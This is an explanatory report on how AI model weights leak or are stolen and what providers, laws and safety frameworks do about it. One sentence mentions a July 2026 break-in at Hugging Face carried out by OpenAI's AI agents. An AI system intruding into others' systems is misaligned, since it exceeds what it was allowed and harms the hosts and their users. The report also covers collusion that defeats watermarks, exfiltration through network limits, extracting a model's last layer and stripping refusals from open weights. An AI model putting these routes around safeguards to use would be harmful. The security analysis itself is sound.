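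Unlike Meta, the French company Mistral gave one of its models to a few selected business customers. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers".

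Mistral presumably had contracts with these customers and knew them far better than Meta knew its applicants. This didn't prevent the leak, because the customer's employee also had access to the file. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its numbers were stored at lower precision to make it smaller, but users soon converted it back into a standard format that they could fine-tune.

Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", but he didn't ask for the files to be removed. He described the model as an old one that Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2, so the company may have lost little, although as chief executive he had reasons to play down the leak. Such a relaxed response would have been much harder to defend if the model had dangerous abilities.

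Llama 3.1 405B leaked on about 22 July 2024, one day before Meta planned to publish it. According to *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, from the newsletter GenAI360, the file was almost 820 GB, which roughly matches 405 billion weights at two bytes each. How it leaked is unconfirmed. GenAI360 repeated an allegation that someone had accidentally exposed it on Hugging Face, while Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024) traced the leak to Microsoft.

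The early copy made little difference to safety because Meta had already decided to publish. Meta's official page, *Llama-3.1-405B* (2024), required people to share their contact details and accept a licence, but anyone who used the torrent skipped both. The same leak would matter more if the provider had planned to use the time left before release. If a launch partner had leaked GLM-5.3 on the first day of Z.ai's two-week delay, defenders would have lost almost all of their head start.

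A team at Microsoft Research Asia, rather than an approved recipient, released WizardLM-2 without the required test for toxic output. Microsoft withdrew this family of three models within hours of announcing it in mid-April 2024. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve a model before publication. In an apology reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it hadn't released a model for months and didn't know the new process.

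People copied the model in the few hours before Microsoft pulled it. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. The hosting company OctoAI was already running it for customers, and later did some of the missing safety testing itself, which it published as *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. In June 2026, more than two years later, OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024) still offered the largest version for $0.62 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Microsoft would have had trouble demanding the model's removal because the team had published it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to redistribute it.

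Unlike better vetting of applicants, a technical lock might have prevented the release of WizardLM-2. Such a lock could stop a publishing account from making a model public until someone outside the team has signed off on the tests.

All four models were also much weaker than the leading models of 2026, so these cases are better evidence of how quickly files spread than of how much damage a leak can do.

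### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

Suppose a provider sends its weights to n recipients, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking them while the weights still matter. If the recipients act independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^n, which passes 50% at 139 recipients. The table shows the result for this rate and two others.

| Recipients | 0.05% chance each | 0.5% chance each | 2% chance each |
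|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 5% | 18% |
| 100 | 5% | 39% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The 0.5% rate is an assumption, and the known cases can't be used to measure the actual rate. Dividing one leak by the number of LLaMA recipients wouldn't give a reliable estimate even if Meta published that number, because the other recipients only had a reason to leak the file for about a week, until the torrent was up. A fair estimate would also need to include the gated releases that never leaked. The rate surely varies by model too, because people are keener to share a famous one.

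Who counts as a recipient also matters. An employee of Mistral's customer leaked the file. If a laboratory gives 20 people access to the weights and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking them, the laboratory has a 9.5% chance of a leak. Ten such laboratories have a 63% chance of at least one leak, even though the provider's list contains only ten names.

The assumption that recipients leak independently is also doubtful. They may store the file with the same cloud company, or read the same forum where users are urging someone to post it. Such links make leaks cluster. For a given average rate, clustering lowers the chance of at least one leak, because some models would have several leaks while others have none. Suppose a provider thinks a model is equally likely to be one that hardly anyone wants to share, with a 0.1% chance of a leak per recipient, or a popular one, with a 0.9% chance. The average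 is still 0.5%. With 1,000 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 63% in the first case and almost 100% in the second. The average of the two is 82%, compared with 99% if leaks were independent. That is still far too high for a provider that needs the weights to stay private.

Vetting lowers the chance that each recipient leaks the weights. If it cuts that chance from 0.5% to 0.1%, the risk of at least one leak among 100 recipients falls from 39% to 9.5%. With 1,000 recipients, the risk falls only from 99% to 63%. As long as the overall risk is small, it roughly equals the number of recipients multiplied by the chance that each one leaks, so a provider that makes each recipient a tenth as likely to leak and then approves ten times as many faces about the same overall risk as before.

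A tenfold improvement is a lot to expect from vetting. It can reject strangers with false credentials, but it is unlikely to identify a respected researcher who believes that all models should be public, or predict who will become over-enthusiastic next year. Reducing the number of copies is more dependable. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) recommends that developers consider structured access for researchers and auditors, which gives people the kind of access their work requires. Many of them could work on the provider's machines without ever receiving the weights, so they couldn't post them. The provider could then reserve copies for the few projects that can't be done any other way.

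### What marked copies can do

A provider that marks each recipient's copy can tell whose file has leaked. LLaMA's torrent contained a similar clue by accident, the download link. A mark spread through the weights is harder for a leaker to remove than a link.

In a simple version, the provider secretly picks 1,000 weights and moves each one very slightly up or down, choosing the directions at random for each recipient. When a copy leaks, the provider compares it with the original and checks whose pattern it matches. An innocent recipient's pattern will match the leaked copy at about 500 of the 1,000 weights by chance, give or take 16. The leaker's pattern will match at all of them. If the leaker compresses or fine-tunes the model and scrambles 400 of those weights, the leaker's pattern will still match at about 800, far more than chance would produce.

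Two recipients who cooperate can compare their copies and scramble the roughly 500 places where they differ. They can't see the other 500, where both copies happen to carry the same mark, and so each of them still matches the leaked copy at about 750 places. Five recipients working together would leave only about 60 marks that none of them could see. Each would then match at about 530 places, too close to chance to single anyone out among hundreds of recipients. Marks therefore work well against one careless or idealistic person and poorly against a group that has planned the leak. (Real schemes can be more elaborate than this one.)

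The provider also needs the leaked file to make the comparison, which it won't have if the holder only offers the model through a website. The provider could instead train each copy to give an unusual answer to a different secret question, then ask the website all the questions. Fine-tuning can remove this kind of fingerprint more easily.

Mensch described the leaked Mistral model as "watermarked", and he knew within days that it had come from an employee of an early-access customer. The watermark may have identified the source, though he didn't say so, but it didn't prevent the leak. Watermarks only deter recipients who know about them, so providers should tell recipients about them before sending the file.

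A match shows which recipient's copy leaked, but the provider still has to find out who took it. The match would be the same whether a dishonest employee leaked the file or an intruder stole it from the recipient's computer. Once the provider knows, it can end the contract, sue, or leave that recipient out of the next release. It can't use the mark to find people who later misuse the model, because everyone who downloads the leaked file gets the same mark.

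### Whom takedowns stop

A takedown works through whoever hosts the file. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* describes the procedure under American copyright law. The copyright owner sends a notice asking the site to remove the material, and a user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice to have it restored. The procedure suits material with a known address on a site that responds to notices, but a torrent has no such site behind it.

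The legal basis for takedown requests is also uncertain, because US copyright law requires a human author and a training program sets the weights. Most hosts will comply anyway to avoid a lawsuit.

Takedowns can greatly reduce the number of people who use a leaked model, which is worth doing if the worry is widespread petty fraud. Casual users mostly rely on the big hosting sites. If the model isn't there, they have to find a torrent, decide whether to trust it, and get the files running without the usual instructions. Some older formats for weights can hide code that runs when someone opens the file. Many people will settle for a legal model instead. Companies have even more reason to avoid the leaked model, and few would build a product on weights they could be sued for using.

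A determined actor would need perhaps an afternoon to find the torrent, and takedown notices can help with the search. GitHub publishes the notices it receives, including Meta's, which contains the full address of Presser's repository.

Speed matters most after an accidental release, when there may be a short period before anyone copies the file. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 within hours and was still too late, but that model had a public announcement and an eager audience. A provider that notices an unannounced upload within minutes could still remove it in time.

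## Theft of weights and copying through an interface

Vetting applicants for access doesn't stop thieves, who don't apply, so preventing theft depends on the provider's security. People who want only a model's abilities may not need its weights, because they can train their own model on its answers.

### Who gains from stolen weights

Training a leading model takes chips, data and expertise that few organisations have. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, points out that someone with the finished weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, meaning how its layers fit together. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

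Stolen weights are still hard to turn into money. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a thief who sold access to the model would lose customers to the original provider, which has more chips and lower costs. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but less if it can download an open model only a few months behind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind the leading American systems. If so, anyone who steals a closed model on its launch day gets about a four-month lead over people who wait for an open one.

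A government or company that has plenty of chips but lags in research would gain the most from stealing an unreleased model. Banerjee gives the example of an internal model that makes AI research five times as fast. A rival that ran a copy in its own laboratories could catch up quickly. A country without the chips to run the model at scale would gain much less. Since a thief could learn little from the weights about how the provider trained them, it would still need its own researchers to build the next model.

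Criminals and terrorists would want the weights so they could remove the model's safeguards. They would gain most if the closed model can do something harmful that no downloadable model can. They are less able than governments to break into a well-defended company, but they could buy a copy from someone who did.

Some thieves might publish the weights because they think all models should be public. A government is less likely to publish stolen weights, because the provider could use a secret test question to prove that the model was its own, which could cause a diplomatic dispute. Banerjee wrote this list of motives quickly. It rests on reasoning about incentives because hardly any thieves are known.

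### NovelAI, October 2022

The best-known publication of stolen weights followed a break-in at NovelAI, a small company that sells subscriptions to story-writing and image-drawing software. The company launched an anime-style image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later an intruder got into its GitHub account and other code repositories, and the stolen files soon appeared on 4chan as a torrent. NovelAI's announcement mentioned only software and source code, but the torrent also contained the weights of the image models. People were soon producing the same kind of pictures at home without a subscription.

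They could do this quickly because NovelAI had made its models by further training Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights were already public. Free programs for running Stable Diffusion needed little change to run the stolen models. Hobbyists then blended the stolen weights with those of other image models and posted the results. Users widely believed that Anything V3, one of the most popular anime models of that winter, was one of these blends. Blending changes every number in the file, so a host that searched for exact copies of NovelAI's models would not have found it.

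NovelAI went on to sell newer models, and the harm seems to have been mostly commercial. The case shows that a thief may publish weights immediately, but a start-up's code repository is a much easier target than the servers of a leading AI company. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They may have left out the NovelAI case because the start-up was an easier target, or because it never confirmed that weights were among the stolen files.

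Hugging Face stores private as well as public models, but the main accounts of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's AI agents do not report a theft of private weights.

### Nine classes of attack

RAND interviewed 32 people for its study, including national security officials, security staff at AI companies and specialists in insider threats. It identified 38 methods that could help someone steal weights and sorted them into nine classes.

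Four of the classes are familiar from other computer crime. Attackers can run unauthorised code on the provider's machines, use stolen passwords, defeat the system that controls access, or go round it, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights in a less secure place. A fifth class is specific to AI and covers flaws in machine-learning software as well as copying through the interface. The remaining four need more preparation or a physical presence:

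- access to data or networks that are hard to reach, such as wiretaps or connections to isolated machines;
- unauthorised physical access, from planting a small device to an armed break-in;
- attacks on suppliers whose software, equipment or services the provider uses;
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired.

Each class of attack can give a thief a separate route to the weights, so better software can't make up for weak staff screening. Some tools are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

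The experts rated how feasible each method would be for attackers of different strength against an average technology company with ordinary protection. Eight methods seemed feasible for states but not for amateurs, professional hackers or crime syndicates. A company that prepares only for attacks it has already seen would probably miss these. RAND warns that most state intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the officials it interviewed knew of major state operations that never became public. This is another reason not to infer much from the lack of known thefts.

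### Five levels of attacker and of security

RAND pairs five levels of attacker with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, should probably stop an attacker at the third level. The table gives the upper limit of each attacker level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a newer RAND report, uses the same definitions.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of one operation, at most | Typical additions |
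|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multi-factor login, regular updates, a reputable cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on monitored servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; or one employee with sensitive access | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
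| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus decades of state infrastructure | A completely isolated network for storage, eight independent layers |

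The largest practical difference is between SL3 and SL4. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 operations of the fourth kind every year. Only a handful of companies train the leading AI models, so a state that wanted their weights could target every one of them more than once a year. A company at SL3 would be relying on no such state trying to steal its weights.

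RAND wrote in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. It also said that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, a weaker claim than it made for the other levels.

The experts mostly agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the measures for SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The lower rows of the table are therefore informed guesses, and a company that meets every requirement in them may still have its weights stolen.

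### Limits on outgoing data and fewer copies

A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer 753 GB, about the size of GLM-5.3, in 1 hour 40 minutes. An intruder working at night might finish before anyone looked at an alarm.

A server that only answers users' questions doesn't need such a fast connection to the outside. A token is about four bytes of text, so a server that writes 100 million tokens a day sends out about 0.4 GB. If hardware limited the server to that amount per day, copying 753 GB out would take more than five years, even if the server sent nothing else.

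The protection is weaker across a whole data centre. With 10,000 such servers, the provider would send out 4,000 GB of text a day, more than five times the size of the weights, so a limit on the total would leave plenty of room for a stolen copy. Limits on each server would work better, but an intruder who controlled 100 servers would still need only about 19 days to send out the weights. Attackers may also be able to shrink the file first, which is the subject of *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). A provider should therefore base its limits on a much smaller file. Even then, the limits would give security staff days or weeks to notice a theft, rather than two hours.

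The people RAND interviewed argued heatedly about these network limits. Some considered them extremely useful, with almost no side effects, while others thought they didn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. How practical the limits are may depend on what the machines are used for. A server that only sends text to customers is easy to limit, but researchers regularly move whole models between machines. Network limits also don't stop someone from walking out with a disk that holds the weights.

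Keeping fewer copies of the weights helps prevent theft because a thief needs only one. If a provider guards its main servers well but leaves a copy on an old research cluster, the weights are only as secure as that cluster. With fewer places to watch, security staff can also investigate each unusual request.

The risk of theft rises with the number of employees who have access, just as it does with the number of approved recipients. If each employee has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or losing control of their account to someone who does, cutting the number with access from 1,000 to 30 lowers the yearly chance of a theft from about 63% to about 3%. Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce the number to the low tens, but others thought this unnecessary or impossible. A provider can avoid much of the conflict between restricting access and letting researchers work by giving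 them software that lets them run and test the model without reading the file.

Nearly all of the experts agreed that confidential computing is valuable. The hardware keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it, so even someone who runs the machine can't read the weights. RAND considered it feasible in the near term but not ready for everyday use as of mid-2024.

### What providers promise

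The large AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe, among other things, how they will protect their weights. The frameworks give more detail about the attackers a company hopes to stop than about its defences, partly because details of the defences would help those attackers.

#### Anthropic and its insiders

Anthropic has published the most detail on how it protects its weights. In October 2024 it listed planned controls for a level of protection it calls ASL-3. Employees would get only temporary access to weights, and would need a stated reason and a colleague's approval. Researchers would work through tools that gave them no direct access, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, before it was sure the model needed it.

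Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the standard. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025) excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", whether or not they worked for a state. Anthropic described the revision as minor.

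AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, disagreed. It noted that the exclusion covers people who can request access to systems that process the weights, which could include many employees. Outside readers of the policy couldn't agree on whether this meant fewer than 100 people or a few thousand. AI Lab Watch presumed that Anthropic made the change because it could not meet the old standard in time, and the dates are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it.

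The exclusion also matters for outsiders, because a hacker who takes over an employee's account has the same access as that employee. RAND's SL3 covers both insiders and crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. Anthropic's revised standard therefore falls short of SL3 on insiders, even though it is meant to stop organised criminals and corporate spies.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The older versions consisted of what Anthropic calls if-then commitments, which required the company to adopt stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. One stricter level, ASL-4, would have protected weights from state-level attackers, although Anthropic had not yet worked out the details. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry.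 It recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic itself plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3 for such models.

Anthropic argues in its policy that risk depends on every leading developer, and that a careful company which slows down alone may let careless ones set the pace. This argument is reasonable when several companies have equally good models, because a thief who can't get into one company can try the next. The argument is much weaker when one company is clearly ahead, because its weights are then the most worth stealing. Anthropic has kept one more ambitious goal for itself, which is "moonshot" research into defences against the best-resourced attackers. It reported in April 2026 that it had launched these projects.

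#### The other companies

OpenAI's framework sets a "High" security standard, which AI Lab Watch judged in 2025 to be about SL2 on RAND's scale or slightly better. The standard doesn't specify which attackers it should stop, so it's hard to tell whether OpenAI meets it. A stricter "Critical" standard was still to come. Google DeepMind ties its framework directly to RAND's scale and recommends levels from SL2 to SL4, with SL4 for AI that does research with almost no human involvement. But it says that its own adoption of these levels may depend on whether other companies adopt similar protection.

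Meta's framework of February 2025 limits access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts. Meta promises protection against hacking "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", which leaves it free to decide that good security costs too much. In its framework of August 2025, xAI aims to stop theft by a motivated non-state actor. That goal roughly corresponds to SL2 or SL3 and does not cover theft by intelligence services.

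So none of the five companies had firmly promised to protect its weights from a state determined to steal them. AI Lab Watch argues that SL5 would take at least a couple of years to build, so a company has to start before it has a model that needs it. It also recognises that SL5 would slow research, and that a company that adopted it alone would lose ground to competitors.

These gradings assess documents, so a company with a vague policy may have excellent security, or the reverse. AI Lab Watch points out that a company can't easily prove its security level even if it wants to. Its later post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that companies either didn't claim to be secure against hacker groups or made claims it considered dubious. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, came to a similar conclusion about states, and said that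 the leading laboratories were not on track to be able to use SL5. It gave the example of Google, which has a strong reputation for security but failed to stop an engineer with ordinary access from taking more than 500 documents about chip design.

In RAND's newer report, published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examine the methods used to build models. Researchers can give these methods away in a conversation, so a provider can't lock them on a few servers as it can its weights. The report cites an earlier estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. A rival with its own chips might therefore prefer the methods to the weights, since it could use them in every later model. The twenty experts in the study's workshop worried most about people, including employees who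 let something slip at a conference.

### Security duties in law

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the machines they run on. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

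A signatory has to state which attackers its security should stop, and the list must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, as well as insiders. It also has to keep a register of where it stores unreleased weights, encrypt them, and protect the software that can read them. If someone takes the weights, it must tell the EU's AI Office within five days of finding out.

The code exempts a model from these security commitments if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one, such as GLM-5.3.

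As open-weight models improve, more closed models can become exempt from the commitments, including some that were expensive to train. Comparing two models is simple if one is worse at everything, but many models have uneven abilities. A closed model for biology might write worse code than GLM-5.3 and still know much more about viruses. A sensible regulator would compare each dangerous ability separately and refuse the exemption if the closed model was ahead in any of them.

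California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe publicly how they protect unreleased weights and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Unauthorised access to weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If an intelligence service copied a model and used it for research, this part of the law would not require the developer to report the theft.

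New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 listed theft of weights, accidental release and unauthorised access as reportable if they showed an increased risk of serious harm. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

A duty to report theft helps other companies, which may face the same intruder, and gives governments time to prepare. But every deadline starts when the provider discovers the incident, so if intruders stay hidden for two years, the report can come more than two years after the break-in even under a 72-hour rule.

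### Recovering one layer

An outsider can also learn something about a model's weights from its answers. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed this in the 2024 paper *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. According to the TWIML AI podcast interview *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini*, they recovered the last layer of commercial models, and their targets included ChatGPT and Google's PaLM-2.

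The last layer turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token the model could write next. The list may have a few thousand numbers, whereas there may be 100,000 possible tokens, so all 100,000 scores are mixtures of the same few thousand numbers. With enough sets of scores, the team could calculate how long the list was and then reconstruct the layer, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

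Extracting this layer from two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, cost less than $20. The team also found the length of the internal list in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that extracting that model's whole layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google responded by restricting the interface features that made the method work.

The result mattered because many people had assumed that an interface revealed nothing exact about a model's weights. However, it did not give anyone a usable copy of the model. A last layer that links 6,000 internal numbers to 150,000 tokens has 900 million weights, or about 0.12% of the weights in a model the size of GLM-5.3, and no one can use them to answer questions without the other layers.

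### Distillation and the accusations of February 2026

Distillation copies what a model can do instead of its weights. Most providers forbid competitors to train on their models' answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, posted on 23 February 2026, accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it reported that the companies used resellers who run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic closed.

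According to Anthropic, the companies mainly wanted Claude's skills in programming, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so it could train its own model on the grades. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns with "high confidence" based on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. Outsiders can't check these findings, because the post describes the evidence without publishing it. The resellers mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, which makes it difficult to count the distillation requests exactly.

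None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar claim that month to a committee of the US House of Representatives, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

#### How much distillation transfers

Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of the Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It uses this claim to defend US export controls on chips, which it has long supported, and it competes with all three companies. It therefore has an interest in a high estimate of how much they gained from copying. Fortune (2026) noted that there is no clear line between such copying and standard industry practice.

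DeepSeek couldn't have built a model's general knowledge of the world from its 150,000 exchanges with Claude. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million tokens, or about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

But a finished model can learn a new skill from far fewer examples. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, to teach smaller models to reason. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are more than 16 times as many. Distillation could therefore have substantially improved MiniMax's model at programming, if the company already had a capable model to train. Distillation doesn't replace the chips, data and engineers needed to make that model, and a rival's model may also copy Claude's mistakes.

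Collecting 13 million answers for distillation would cost about $390,000, at $15 per million tokens and 2,000 tokens per answer, while developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Stealing the weights would yield an exact copy of the model, but the thief would first have to defeat the provider's security. A company that can already train good models may get enough of the benefit from distillation, at much less risk.

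Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the original. All three accused companies publish open-weight models, so abilities copied from a closed model like Claude could end up in public weights even if the closed model's own weights are well secured.

#### Detecting the copying

A single request for distillation can look like normal work. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, which becomes suspicious only when hundreds of linked accounts send tens of thousands of variations. So a limit on each account does little to stop distillation. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

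In response, Anthropic uses software to look for coordinated accounts and shares what it finds with other laboratories and cloud companies. It has also tightened checks on accounts in programmes for education, security research and start-ups, because distillers often used them. The stricter checks will delay or exclude some of the students and small companies these programmes are meant to help. Anthropic is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. This will be difficult, because a clear explanation that helps a person learn a method can usually help another model learn it too.

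## What determined actors can do with weights they hold

What people can do with a model's weights depends mostly on their skill, money and patience. It makes little difference whether they downloaded the file, stole it or got it from a leak. An intelligence service and a teenager with a laptop could hold identical copies, and "determined actor" could describe either, so an estimate of the danger has to specify who has the model.

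### Six attributes and four tiers

AI companies are often vague about whom they are trying to stop. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compared the safety policies of twelve companies. Several used terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. The start-up Magic was unusually precise, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Large open-weight developers such as MiniMax and DeepSeek had mostly published nothing of the kind as of April 2026, although they have the least control over who uses their models.

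Zhang proposes rating actors on six attributes. Technical sophistication is their skill with AI models, and domain knowledge is what they already know about the harmful activity, such as hacking or virology. Organisation covers how many people there are and how they divide the work. Infrastructure is the equipment and access they already have, and money determines what else they could buy. The last attribute is time, including time to prepare.

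The table rates three invented actors. The fraudster tricks people on dating sites into sending him money, the criminal group breaks into companies and demands ransoms, and the state programme develops cyberattacks and biological weapons.

| Attribute | Lone fraudster | Criminal group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic: writes prompts | Advanced: builds software around models | Expert: alters the weights |
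| Domain knowledge | Knows the common tricks | Can carry out a break-in and fix problems alone | Includes leading specialists |
| Organisation | One person | 20 people with set roles | 300 people in a permanent institution |
| Infrastructure | A laptop and the public internet | Its own servers and tools | Large laboratories and computing centres |
| Money | $800 | $400,000 | $50 million |
| Time | Two weeks | Three months | Three years |
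| Tier in Tse and colleagues | Ordinary user | Professional team | Well-resourced actor |

The last row comes from the framework by Tse and colleagues, which sorts actors into four tiers. Ordinary users run a model unmodified and rely on other people's tools. Skilled developers, the tier missing from the table, can fine-tune a model on a single server. Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build agents, programs that let a model carry out long tasks by itself. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the developer's own.

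These tiers are simpler than Zhang's ratings, but they mostly measure what someone can do to the model. A weapons scientist who has never fine-tuned anything would count as an ordinary user, even though she could do far more harm with a good answer than most programmers could.

Zhang based the bands for money on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make sarin, a nerve agent. Zhang admits that the top band rests on very few cases. The figures also mostly predate capable AI models, so they are a better guide to what attackers can afford than to what the money would buy now.

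### Safeguards that disappear with the provider

If the fraudster used a closed model, the provider might filter out his messages or close his account. The ransom group would worry more about the provider's logs, because they would show which companies it planned to attack. The state programme has the most to hide, since a foreign provider's records could reveal its targets to a rival government. Privacy may be a better reason for a state to run its own copy than avoiding refusals.

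All three can avoid these problems by running the weights themselves, which leaves investigators with no provider records to request. Tse and colleagues point out that this also makes provenance labels less reliable. A provider can mark text or images from its own servers as AI-generated, but people who hold the weights can run them without the marking software and can remove marks that the developer trained into the model.

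Account bans are less effective than they sound, though. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on the Financial Times, describes an underground market in stolen access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Google's researchers found discounts of up to 97%, at which a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account. So the fraudster may already have a cheap way to misuse a closed model, although the provider can still filter his requests and read them later.

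A downloaded model still has its refusals, but holders can remove them. It may also have gaps in its knowledge where the developer kept a dangerous subject out of the training data. According to ITmedia's Japanese news report *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove most of GLM-5.3's refusals, and the model kept most of its abilities.

The fraudster can't afford that sum, but it is only about 1% of the criminal group's budget. Besides paying for computing, someone has to know how to make the edit, but one person can make it and share the result with everyone else.

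### Stripped models that anyone can download

Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team or well-resourced actor removes a model's refusals and publishes the altered version, which ordinary users then download and run. A fraudster can therefore use an altered model without learning how to alter one. This means the tiers aren't independent, and a developer that asks only whether an ordinary user could remove the safeguards overlooks the easier route of downloading a model that someone else has altered.

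Stripping a model's safeguards no longer takes much skill. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WXXI News (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, 2026) that this used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory. Free tools now automate much of it, and for some models the process can take a few minutes on a cheap laptop. Models the size of GLM-5.3 need far more computing power.

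*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with labels showing that someone had removed their safeguards. WXXI News had reported more than 6,000 in May, up from about 600 in 2024, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported more than 8,000. The three counts used different labels or search terms, so they can't be used to calculate an exact growth rate. One original model can also account for many entries, since people upload it in several sizes and formats.

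The security company ThreatDown counted 75 new models of this kind published in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026. It also counted 22 million downloads of such models in 30 days, an average of about 3,700 for each of roughly 6,000 models. Download counts can exceed the number of users because automated systems can download the same file repeatedly.

Many users are surely harmless. Some are security testers who need a model that will write an attack, and others are tired of models that refuse innocent questions. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the automated tools, told Stokel-Walker that removing the refusals just "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research is the basis for the technique, said he felt "a bit torn".

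#### How Hugging Face responded

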